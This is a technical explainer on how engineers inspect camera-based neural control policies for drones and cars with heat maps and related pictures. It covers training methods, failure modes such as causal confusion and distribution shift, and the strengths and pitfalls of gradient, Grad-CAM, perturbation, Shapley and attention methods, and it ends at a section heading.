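# Visual inspection of camera-based control policies in drones and other safety-critical systems

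## How a network steers from camera images, and how it fails

Neural networks control some drones, cars and aircraft by turning camera images into commands, such as a steering angle, a velocity, a thrust or a motor signal. The learned function that maps what the machine senses to what it does next is called its policy. Training sets the policy's numerical weights, which can't be read as rules about trees or pedestrians, so engineers make pictures to study what the policy is doing. They colour the camera image by how strongly each part influenced the command (a heat map), generate images from the network's internal state, plot the position the network estimates, or display its internal values directly. They then judge from these pictures whether the policy works for the right reasons. Whether such inspection catches faults before a machine goes into service is an empirical question, and it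 is hard to answer without some idea of what happens between a camera frame and a motor.

### One control step

In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) put a camera on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone with four rotors, and trained a policy to fly it to random goal positions in their flight space. The policy runs at 50 Hz, so one control step lasts 20 milliseconds. At each step it receives a stack of four grey camera frames of 64 × 64 pixels, because a single frame carries no information about speed. It also receives gyroscope and accelerometer readings, the previous command and the coordinates of the goal. It outputs a desired attitude (how the body should tilt and which way it should face) and a total thrust for the rotors.

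The frames go first through four convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In symbols, the value at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = φ( b + Σ w_k(u, v) · x_k(i + u, j + v) )

where x_k is the k-th input channel (here, one of the four frames), w_k holds the filter's weights for that channel, b is a constant, φ is the nonlinear function, and the sum runs over all channels k and all positions (u, v) inside the filter. The grid of values y that one filter produces is a feature map. It has high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern, a vertical edge for instance, and low values elsewhere. The next layer takes the whole stack of feature maps as its input, so its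 filters respond to arrangements of patterns over a wider patch of the scene.

In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to fly drones through forests. Its input is a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, reduced to 16 × 12 pixels. The image passes through three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters. If the layers add no padding at the borders, their output maps shrink to 15 × 11, then 13 × 9, then 11 × 7, and the last layer produces 128 maps of 77 values each. The network then compresses these 9,856 numbers into 192. It is tiny by current standards and runs on a $21 computer, but watching its last layer during flight would still mean looking at 128 maps fifteen times a second.

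In the Crazyflie policy, further layers combine the image features with the sensor readings and output both a command and an estimate of the drone's own position, orientation and velocity. The estimate serves as an extra training target, which Schuck and colleagues found critical for stable training. (Other designs make more use of such readable estimates, including *SkyDreamer* (2025), a racing policy that goes from pixels straight to motor commands.) A workstation does the computing and radios the command to the drone, where a conventional low-level controller converts the commanded attitude and thrust into rotor speeds. The camera tilts and moves with the drone, so the next frame depends partly on the last command.

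The network operates in a closed loop, so each command changes what the camera sees next. The loop also has delays. During training, Schuck and colleagues simulated delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds for the camera and up to another 20 for the command, so a command may respond to a view that is one to four steps old. On the real drone, the policy reached ten goals in a row.

Convolutional layers are common in this field but not universal. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) gave their policy a photograph of the destination instead of coordinates. The policy also runs at 50 Hz and commands thrust and rotation rates. It processes this photograph and the camera image with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. Inspection methods that rely on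 convolutional feature maps cannot be applied to that transformer.

### Pipelines, and policies without stages

The older design for an autonomous drone splits navigation into stages. Zhang and colleagues describe four: localisation works out where the drone is, mapping records the obstacles, planning picks a path, and control follows it. A person can check what passes from each stage to the next. If the drone hits a tree, an engineer can look up whether the tree was on the map.

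An end-to-end policy turns images into commands without producing a map or a path. Its advocates mainly want speed. Separate mapping and planning stages take time, and each stage inherits the errors of the one before. In simulated comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, a mapping-based system did fairly well below 3 m/s but got much worse as the target speed rose, while their own policy kept a high success rate. Much of the interest in visual inspection comes from wanting to recover some of the information that engineers lose by giving up the map.

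Many systems fall in between. In the landing task in *E2E-Fly* (2026), the policy receives the drone's position and speed, along with an image in which an earlier step has labelled the objects. *Stereo-Planner* (2026) uses images from a pair of colour cameras to produce a planned trajectory rather than motor commands.

### Where the weights come from

Imitation learning fits the policy to the commands of an expert, who may be a human driver or a conventional controller. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, in which the trainer records what the expert saw and did, then fits the network to predict the expert's actions from what it saw. Schuck and colleagues used a variant in which the partly trained policy flew in simulation. At every point, they computed what a conventional controller with exact knowledge of the drone's state would have commanded, and they trained the policy to match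 it. The expert flew in only 10% of the simulated environments, so the training data included the policy's own mistakes and their corrections.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The policy acts in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make commands that led to higher scores more likely. In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) trained a racing drone from colour images with a reward of +10 for passing a gate, −4 for a collision and, at every other step, one point per metre gained towards the next gate, less a small penalty for fast rotation. The reward doesn't specify which parts of the image should matter, so the policy can learn to rely on any part that helps raise the score.

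Many projects combine imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Nascivera and colleagues tested their policy on 1,000 simulated flights in unfamiliar buildings. It succeeded on 64.8% of flights with imitation learning alone and 82.3% after they added reinforcement learning. With both methods, 89 flights crashed and 88 timed out.

### How good policies go wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of use and those of training. Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*. Their quadrotor has to fly through a 25 × 80 cm gap, using inertial readings and the positions of the gap's corners in the camera image. A policy trained on static gaps got through 98.9% of them in simulation but only 6.6% of swinging gaps, while a policy trained for swinging gaps got through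 99.3%. A swinging gap and a tilted static one can look the same in a single frame, so a still image may not reveal the shift. Bianco and colleagues suspect that the policy fails in the last moments before the crossing, when the gap is out of the camera's view but still moving, though their experiment does not isolate that cause.

Leaving the simulator is also a shift. The policy for swinging gaps fell from 99.3% to 81% success in a more realistic simulator, then succeeded in 8 of 10 real flights. Policies that use ordinary colour images must also handle differences in texture and lighting between rendered and real scenes, which *Stereo-Planner* identifies as an obstacle to transfer. A policy can also overfit to one environment. Zhang and colleagues tested a rival system that flew well in the simulated forest where it had trained but had very low success rates in a simulated city.

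A spurious cue is an image feature that predicted the right command in training but does not cause it to be right. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a network learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, including a lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for many frames in a row, so the rule "brake if the lamp is on" predicts their behaviour very well and misses only the first moment of each stop. When the network drives the car, the lamp is off until the car brakes, and the network waits for the lamp before braking, so the car does not brake. Covering the dashboard in the training images removes the problem.

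In this failure, called causal confusion, the network learns to treat a correlate of the expert's action as its cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and, through the braking, lights the lamp.

The lamp is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also tested policies trained to play the video game Pong from recorded play. One version saw the plain screen, and the other saw the screen with a small symbol showing the previous action. The version with the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a near-photorealistic game, where one of two otherwise identical networks received the car's recent path as an extra input. That network had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings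 (0.83 against 0.99), but when driving in the game it covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

This is a reason for some caution about the Crazyflie policy, whose inputs include its own previous command. Removing that input would not obviously solve the problem. When Nascivera and colleagues removed previous commands from their network, its error in estimating pose and motion on recorded flights rose fourfold, because scale and speed are hard to judge from a camera alone. Both groups trained on flights flown by the policy itself, which gives some protection because a policy that merely repeats its last command soon ends up somewhere the expert's corrections penalise it.

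The third way to fail is through small errors that build up in closed loop, which can happen even in a familiar scene with no misleading features. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) found that their real drone needed a thrust command of about 1.15 g to hover, compared with 1 g in the model used for training. One policy commanded 1 g, and the drone sank. By a rough calculation, the shortfall causes a downward acceleration of about 1.3 m/s², which lowers the drone by a quarter of a millimetre over one control step of 20 milliseconds. The distance fallen grows with the square of the time, so if the policy keeps giving the same command, the drone is 64 cm lower after fifty steps and falling at 1.3 m/s.

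Lee and colleagues fixed this by randomly varying the strength of gravity during training, so the policy had to correct its thrust according to how the drone was actually moving. The new policy went up to 1.3 g and reached its target height. In other cases the drift starts outside the policy. Zhang and colleagues flew one version of their policy on velocity estimates from a visual tracking system. The estimates drifted at high speed, and the drone hit obstacles such as trees. A version without velocity input did better.

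In practice the three combine. When a drone drifts half a metre off the expert's path, its camera may show a view that the expert's recordings don't contain. The network's next command is then less reliable, and the view after that is even less like the recordings.

### What a low error on recordings leaves open

The easiest way to test a policy is to run it on recorded images and compare its commands with the expert's. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared the results of such tests with actual driving and found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Choosing better recordings and a better error measure considerably improved the agreement between test results and driving performance.

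Two steering policies can both be wrong by one degree on every recorded frame and still drive differently. If one alternates between erring left and right while the other always errs left, their average absolute error is the same, but the second car leaves the road. Testing on a recording doesn't reveal this because each new frame results from the expert's steering, regardless of the policy's output. Recordings also consist mostly of uneventful frames, so a policy can miss the first moment of braking every time and still have a low average error.

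So the policy has to be tested in flight, and flights are expensive. Bianco and colleagues give a 95% interval of 49 to 94% for their 8 successes in 10. The Crazyflie succeeded in all ten of its flights, but a policy that fails on a quarter of its flights would do the same about one time in eighteen, if the flights are independent. Simulators can supply thousands of flights, but they introduce the shift described above. A picture that revealed a fault without a crash would therefore be very useful.

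### What the pictures are for

How good a picture has to be depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is debugging during development. Part of Romero and colleagues' network reconstructs the camera image from the network's internal state, and they compared these reconstructions at several points in training. The reconstructions were vague after 400,000 steps and after a million; only those from ten million steps showed the lines on the floor and the proper shape of a gate. An engineer who sees a smeared gate has a reason to keep training or look for a bug. If the picture is misleading, the engineer loses some time, and the next simulated flight will probably reveal the mistake.

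The decision to let a machine fly near people has to rest on evidence collected beforehand, so a picture can support it only if it carries information about flights the machine has not yet made. Reconstructions like those Romero and colleagues made could not do this for a drone with a real camera, however good they were, because even the real drone in their experiments flew on rendered images.

After release, a run-time monitor has to reduce the signal to a number and a threshold, because nobody can study pictures at 50 Hz. Testers can then count how many failures the monitor catches and how many of its alarms are false. *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes a drone that continually predicts whether it can get through the gap ahead. When the experimenters switched the target to an irregular hole partly blocked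 by an obstacle, the predicted value dropped sharply and triggered the program that switches the drone's behaviour.

The pictures also differ in purpose. Some are meant to show what information about the scene is present inside the network (what the policy perceives), and others which of that information changes the command (what it uses). In the car with the dashboard lamp, the network's internal values might well contain information about both the pedestrian and the lamp. A picture showing that the pedestrian is represented would then falsely reassure people, because it wouldn't show which of the two moves the brake.

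A policy can respond to the right part of an image and still fail. For example, a car can brake because of a pedestrian but brake too late. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the drone that sank had a fault in its thrust calibration, so there is no reason to expect that a heat map over its depth image would have looked wrong.

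## How heat maps of a command are computed

A heat map measures influence on one number. In image classification, where most heat-map methods began, the number is the score of a class such as "dog". In control, it is a component of the command, such as a steering angle or a climb rate. If c is that number and x is the image, the policy computes c = f(x) with its other inputs held fixed. An attribution method gives each pixel or patch a score for its influence on c. Methods define influence differently, so two of them can produce quite different heat maps from the same network and image.

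### Gradients

The plainest measure of influence is the derivative of the command with respect to each pixel:

M_i(x) = ∂c/∂x_i

The derivative of c with respect to pixel i is the rate at which c would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Programs compute it by backpropagation, the method also used to train networks. They run the network forward on the image, then apply the chain rule backward through the layers from c to the pixels. One backward pass computes the derivatives for all pixels. The Crazyflie policy takes four frames of 64 × 64 pixels, so it has 16,384 derivatives, which together take only a few times as much computation as a single command.

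The picture is as sharp as the camera image but usually speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested a reason. They added noise too faint for a person to see, and the derivative for a single pixel swung sharply even though the network went on classifying the image correctly. A derivative taken at one exact image may therefore be a poor guide to nearly identical images. Their remedy is to average the maps of n noisy copies:

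M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_s M(x + ε_s)

where each ε_s is random Gaussian noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel range looked best to them, and the picture hardly changed beyond 50 copies, which means 50 backward passes per frame. They judged the results by eye, for lack of any ground truth, so their evidence is that SmoothGrad maps are more plausible. Whether the maps are also more faithful is a separate matter. (ThirdEye, a failure monitor for self-driving cars, uses SmoothGrad maps.)

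Averaging over a small neighbourhood does not help where the function is flat. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the input clearly matters. But the output stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

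The last layer of some policies limits the command to a permitted range. In the hardest evasive turn, the command is at its limit, where the limiting function is nearly flat, so the gradient of the turn rate almost vanishes over the whole image. One way to avoid this is to differentiate the value just before the limiting function.

Integrated Gradients handles flat regions differently. It compares the image x with a baseline image x′ and averages the gradient along the straight path between them:

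IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. Programs approximate the integral with a few dozen blends of the two images, and 50 is typical according to He and colleagues.

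The method dates from 2017 and is still in use. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies it to robots that navigate using natural-language instructions and camera images.

### Grad-CAM and a command of zero

Grad-CAM scores the cells of feature maps instead of pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its maps still record where things are but respond to something closer to whole objects than to edges. The method has four steps when applied to a command.

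1. Run the network forward and keep the feature maps A_k of the chosen layer.
2. Work back from c to that layer and average the derivative over the Z cells of each map, which gives the map a weight: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂c/∂A_k(i, j).
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) ).
4. Enlarge L to the size of the camera image and lay it over the image as colour.

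The ReLU in the third step makes sense for a classifier, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence for one class, and regions with negative totals probably belong to other classes. In control, a negative total means that the region pushes the command in the other direction.

Suppose the command c is a turn rate, positive to the right, and the last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. The first map responds to an object at the top left, where it has the value 1. The second responds to an object at the bottom right, where it has the value 2. All other cells are zero. The rest of the network multiplies every cell of the first map by 0.5 and every cell of the second by −0.25, then adds the results. This gives c = 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, so the drone flies straight. The derivative of c with respect to a cell is the same for every cell in a map, so the Grad-CAM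 weights are 0.5 and −0.25.

| | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| First map × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second map × −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| After the ReLU | 0.5 | 0 |

The finished heat map has one bright spot, at the top left, and is blank over the second object. But removing the second object changes the command from 0 to 0.5, and the drone turns right. The two objects affect the command equally strongly, and the drone flies straight only because their effects cancel.

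The same arithmetic is more misleading when the drone turns left. The command is then negative, so a Grad-CAM map of the raw turn rate highlights the regions that pushed to the right, against the drone's turn. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients, which they meant to show what counts against a class. In the example, this variant leaves the top left blank and gives the second object 0.5. A signed command therefore needs both maps, or a single map without the ReLU that shows pushes to the right in one colour and pushes to the left in another.

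Averaging the derivatives in the second step can also hide features that affect the command. For example, a feature map might respond to tree trunks anywhere in the view, and the policy might turn right for a trunk on the left and left for a trunk on the right. The derivatives are then positive in one half of the map and negative in the other, so they average to zero, and Grad-CAM gives the map no weight wherever the trunk is. Classifiers seldom have this problem because an object's class does not depend on its position in the image, but steering depends on position almost by definition. The drone network of He and colleagues avoids the problem by reducing each feature map to its average before the control layers, so all cells of a map have the same derivative.

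The choice of layer also affects the heat map. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, got their best Grad-CAM maps of video-game policies from the first convolutional layer. Maps from later layers located objects less precisely and were more often inverted, with the background bright and the objects dark.

Researchers still commonly use Grad-CAM on policies ten years after its publication. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) uses it on a robot's hand movements, and *CMRL* (Hong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses it on a drone that avoids obstacles of very different sizes.

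### Methods that pass values backwards

VisualBackProp came out of work on self-driving cars at the chipmaker Nvidia. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016, *VisualBackProp*) wanted a sharp debugging image that a car's computer could produce while driving. In one of their steering networks, the convolutional layers shrink an image of 640 × 135 pixels to a single row of 17 cells. A Grad-CAM map from that last layer would have no vertical detail, so it could not separate a car from the sky above it.

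Their method combines the coarse maps of the deep layers with the fine maps of the shallow ones. A program first averages all the feature maps of each layer into one map. It takes the average map of the deepest layer, enlarges it to the size of the layer before, and multiplies the two cell by cell. It then enlarges the product and multiplies again, until it arrives at the size of the camera image. With x̄_l for the average map of layer l and m_l for the mask at that layer,

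m_L = x̄_L, and m_(l−1) = enlarge(m_l) · x̄_(l−1)

The last step scales the result to between 0 and 1. Because of the multiplications, a region is bright only if the network responds to it at every depth.

Computing a mask took 2.0 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip of the time. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method it was compared with, took 24.6 milliseconds, longer than the 20-millisecond control step at 50 Hz. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, displayed the resulting picture on a screen in Nvidia's test car, below the view from the front camera. The car's network, PilotNet, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones and outputs the inverse of the turning radius.

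VisualBackProp is fast because it does not compute a gradient. Its formula therefore does not include the command c, so a policy that controls both steering and braking has the same mask for both. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which used the method on a small one-person vehicle, points out that it omits the fully connected layers and so may not mark the regions that contribute to the output.

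In the example with two objects, the average of the two feature maps is 0.5 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right. Both objects appear, unlike with Grad-CAM, but the second looks twice as strong although the two have equal effects. A third feature map that the control layers multiplied by zero would show up just as brightly. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues prove that their scores approximate each pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, but their proof does not cover how that layer affects steering.

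VisualBackProp is now mostly of historical interest. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) chose it for a PilotNet-style network in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* because its inventors had designed it for PilotNet.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and shares out the value of c among the units in the network. Each unit passes its share back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays roughly the same from layer to layer. In this basic form, the method has nothing to share out when the command is exactly zero, which is a problem when zero means "straight ahead". The method is older than Grad-CAM but still in use. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies it to an end-to-end driving model to trace an output back to features inside the network, and a feature back to the image.

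### Changing the image and watching the command

One way to test whether a tree affects a drone's command is to cover the tree in the camera image and see whether the command changes. Perturbation methods do this patch by patch. They need no gradients, only the ability to run the policy on altered images.

The difficulty is what to put in place of the patch. A grey square removes the tree but adds four sharp edges and a new object. In a depth image it is worse, since a square of constant value is a flat panel floating at a fixed distance. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred the patch instead. If I is the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft round mask centred on position (i, j), the altered frame is

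Φ(I, i, j) = I · (1 − M) + A · M

with the multiplications done pixel by pixel. The frame is unchanged far from (i, j) and blurred close to it. In the video game Pong, this makes the position of the ball uncertain without deleting the ball. The score for the position is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

Here π stands for the raw scores that the network gives the possible actions. The frames measured 80 × 80 pixels, and scoring every fifth position along each side took 16 × 16 = 256 runs of the network for one heat map. Ten seconds of flight at 50 Hz would take 128,000 runs, which is feasible after the flight on recorded frames but not on board.

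Squaring the change removes its direction. In the two-object example, the two removals move the command by 0.5 in opposite directions, but both objects get a score of 0.125. For a single command component, c(x) minus c for the altered image can be used without squaring, and it shows that one object pushes the command right and the other pushes it left. Blurring a depth image also causes errors, because it mixes a near trunk with the distant background and creates a surface at a distance where there is nothing.

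Recent work reduces the number of runs. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) divides the images from a car's cameras into irregular patches of similar colour and groups the patches into larger regions. The method then searches for the regions that matter most and subdivides only those.

Changing one patch at a time also fails when the image contains the same information twice. Suppose a car keeps its lane as long as at least one of two lane markings is visible. Erasing the left marking changes nothing, and neither does erasing the right one, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by considering every combination of present and absent features. For a set F of features, the value of feature i is

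φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all the subsets of F that leave out i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fractions weight the subsets so that φ_i equals the average effect of adding feature i when the features arrive in random order. Whichever lane marking arrives first makes the whole difference and the other makes none, so each gets ½. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with every feature absent.

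The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each feature, so twenty image regions have more than a million. He and colleagues therefore used DeepSHAP, an approximation that takes a single backward pass, and applied it to feature maps instead of pixels. Their drone policy receives a depth image and six numbers describing the drone's motion and the way to the goal, and it outputs a forward speed, a climb speed and a turn rate. Their method, SHAP-CAM, averages each feature map of the last convolutional layer to a single number and computes that number's Shapley value for one of the three commands. It then adds up the feature maps, weighted by these values instead of the mean gradients used in Grad-CAM. Each frame gets three heat maps, one for each command.

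The six other numbers also get Shapley values, whereas a heat map covers only the image. At the start of one flight, the drone turned mainly because of the angle between its heading and the goal. Any heat map of that moment would still have had a brightest region, even though the image was not the main cause of the turn.

SHAP-CAM distorts the sizes of contributions. In the two-object example, the Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5, measured against an empty scene. Multiplying them by the feature maps gives 0.5 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right. The second object looks twice as important as the first because the strength of its feature map is counted twice, once in the Shapley value and once in the multiplication.

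### Attention weights

The methods so far analyse a network after it has computed a command. Attention weights are part of the computation itself. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image by a list of numbers. When it updates element i, which may be a patch or a slot reserved for the action, it mixes in information from every patch j in proportion to a weight:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

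Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from elements i and j, and their dot product measures how well they match. The weights a_ij for each i are positive and add up to 1. The layer then computes Σ_j a_ij v_j, where v_j is the content that patch j contributes.

To draw a heat map, engineers colour each image patch by the weight from the action's slot to that patch. This takes almost no extra computation because the network has already computed the weights, though some fast implementations do not store them. *VLA-Trace* (2026) does this for robot policies built on models first trained on images and text, averaging the weights over the slots that stand for the action.

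An attention map resembles a Grad-CAM map, but its weights measure only how much of each patch's content goes into the mix in one layer, not whether that content matters. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a content of 0 contributes nothing, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a content of 5 contributes 0.5, and later layers may discard even that. The weights also have no sign, and there are no separate values for steering and speed unless the network has separate slots for them. *STAR* (2026), a method for adjusting robot policies while they run, changed the gradient maps of a policy noticeably but left its attention maps almost the same.

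Transformers also have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights called heads, so producing a single heat map requires choosing how to merge them. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) divides each head's map by its own maximum and keeps the highest value at every position. It then shows values below the median in the darkest shade and the top 2% in the brightest, so at least half of the image looks irrelevant whatever the weights were. The maps for different words of the accompanying text were visually indistinguishable. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which constrained only the pooled result and not the individual rows of weights.

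Some methods combine attention with gradients. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026), which studies a model that plans actions from images and language, weights the model's attention by the gradient of the selected action's score, so the heat map is specific to that action.

### Choosing a number to explain

For a classifier, the natural choice of c is the score of the class it picked. Some policies also choose from a fixed set of options. In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone that could only go left, forward or right, and drew a Grad-CAM map of the probability of each action. Evidence for going left raises the probability of "left", so the positive part of that map shows the evidence for going left, as a reader would expect.

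Most drones and cars take continuous commands with several components. The cleanest approach is to compute a map for each component, as in SHAP-CAM. *Act to See, See to Act* computes its Grad-CAM maps from the output for the hand's x and y position. Hong and colleagues' drone policy commands accelerations, but their description does not specify which component the maps explain. Readers need to know this because an obstacle can determine how a drone turns without affecting its climb.

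*STAR* reduces a whole movement to one number. The robot policy plans several actions ahead. Its average action u is a vector, and the score is the projection of u onto its own direction:

s = u · d, where d = u / ‖u‖ stays fixed during differentiation

The gradient of s shows which pixels would make the robot move more or less in the direction it has already chosen. Pixels that would only change the direction get a score of zero. For example, if a drone is flying straight ahead with no sideways velocity, a pole that affects only the sideways velocity would get a score of zero. Averaging over the planned actions has a similar effect, because a swerve to the left and back to the right around an obstacle averages to almost no sideways motion. Summing the raw components is no better, because degrees per second and metres per second are not comparable, and the component with the larger numbers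 dominates.

For policies that output actions as a sequence of symbols, *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* holds the chosen sequence fixed and computes the heat map from the single score the model assigns to it. This suits a navigation robot that chooses between "turn left" and "go forward", but it does not explain each action separately.

A heat map also depends on how its scores are scaled, which readers are seldom told. Most programs stretch each map so that its highest score gets the brightest colour. A frame in which no region had much influence can then look as striking as one in which a single tree determined the command. Rosynski and colleagues found that maps scaled frame by frame flickered, while scaling over a whole video made them change smoothly and showed weak gradients as weak. Smilkov and colleagues had to cap the highest 1% of values because a few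 extreme pixels otherwise left the rest of the map nearly black.

### Baselines and memory

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values explain the difference between the command for this image and the command for a baseline, so the explanation depends on which baseline is chosen. A black image is a common baseline in object recognition, but in a depth image black may mean an obstacle touching the lens or a missing measurement, depending on the encoding. As a baseline, He and colleagues used a depth image taken at the drone's normal height with no obstacles in view, and set the drone's state to at rest, 70 metres from the goal and facing it.

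Given that baseline, their policy commanded forward flight at 3.71 m/s and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. The baseline should produce no turn, so the slight turn is a quirk of the trained network, but all the explanations are relative to this baseline command. When the policy later commands no turn, the contributions must add up to −4.15 degrees per second, so they account for a left turn relative to the baseline even though an observer would see no turn.

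Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so a pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which never shows up if the baseline is black. On a depth camera that encodes near things as small numbers, an all-zero baseline would make the obstacles closest to the drone fainter in the heat map. Patch methods also have to choose a replacement value, and in its masking tests *STAR* fills the removed object with the average colour of the image.

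Memory complicates heat maps because a command then depends on more than the current frame. When a policy receives a stack of frames, as the Crazyflie's does, the gradient gives a separate map for each frame. Rosynski and colleagues usually displayed only the map for the latest frame. They note that averaging signed maps over the stack is risky because positive and negative values cancel. Grad-CAM merges the frames automatically because its feature maps already mix them. In one game, it showed both the earlier and current positions of moving objects.

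Other policies have a recurrent memory, an internal state that each frame updates. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame. If the memory already holds information from earlier frames about where the ball is heading, blurring the ball now changes little, and the ball gets a low score although the policy depends on it. In their Pong maps, the ball hardly registered while it approached the policy's paddle. They attributed this to the game's predictable motion, which is much the same explanation, because a policy that can predict the ball's path from memory doesn't need to detect the ball in the current frame.

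*Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* makes the restriction explicit. It saves the policy's memory just before an action, repeats the decision with that memory frozen, and describes the result as a map conditioned on both the memory and the action. Two identical frames can have different maps if the policy reached them by different routes. The memory in Hong and colleagues' drone covers the last second, but a map drawn over one depth image cannot show what the drone passed half a second ago. An engineer can extend the gradient or the blur to earlier frames, which adds one map for each frame.

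None of this covers a command's later effects in closed loop. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, score inputs over entire runs of a simulated robot arm. They divide a successful run into phases, intervene on one kind of input (camera, joint readings or instruction) during chosen phases, and follow the consequences to the end of the task. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important kind of input changed from phase to phase. Their method produces a table of scores by input and phase rather than a heat map of pixels, and every entry requires new runs in a simulator.

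### Resolution, cost and access

| Method | Finest detail | Work per frame | Access needed | Examples from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Pixel | One forward and one backward pass | Weights | *STAR* |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | About 50 of each | Weights | |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | About 50 of each, plus a baseline | Weights | *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* |
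| Grad-CAM | Cell of a feature map | One forward and a partial backward pass | Weights and feature maps | Hong and colleagues |
| VisualBackProp | Nearly pixel | Less than a forward pass | Feature maps | |
| Relevance propagation | Pixel | One forward and one modified backward pass | Weights and all layers | *Driving the Wrong Way* |
| Perturbation | Patch | Hundreds of forward passes | Inputs and outputs only | *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* |
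| SHAP-CAM | Cell of a feature map | One forward and one backward pass, plus a baseline | Weights and feature maps | |
| Attention weights | Image patch | Almost nothing extra | Internal weights of a transformer | *VLA-Trace* |

Fine detail in a heat map can come from the image itself. Multiplying scores by pixel values, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline, copies the image's edges into the map. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge between black and white can then appear in the map even if the underlying scores have no edge there. Enlarging a coarse map from 17 cells to 640 pixels produces smooth blobs. If one blob covers both a thin pole and the wall behind it, an engineer cannot tell from the map which of the two the drone avoided.

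The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the network. A manufacturer can use any method in the table. An outside tester who has only the finished product, without access to the network inside, can feed the product altered images and record the commands. This limits them to perturbation and to Shapley values estimated from many such trials. Both require a way to replace the camera's images and, if the policy has memory, a way to return it to the same internal state before each trial.

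## What visual inspection has shown in drones

Luo and colleagues made three kinds of picture of three drone policies. They already knew what each policy could do, so readers can check the pictures against that. The task was to collect cubes in AirSim, a drone simulator from Microsoft. At every step, the policy received a camera image and output a probability for each of three actions (left, forward and right), and the program sampled one action from these probabilities. The good policy collected nearly all the cubes. The poor policy, trained only briefly, collected cubes only by luck. The third policy collected cubes straight ahead or to the right but never went left.

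Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) described the experiment again at greater length in *Reinforcement Learning and Trustworthy Autonomy*, adding new pictures and reporting one unexpected fault.

### Sorting the frames by likeness

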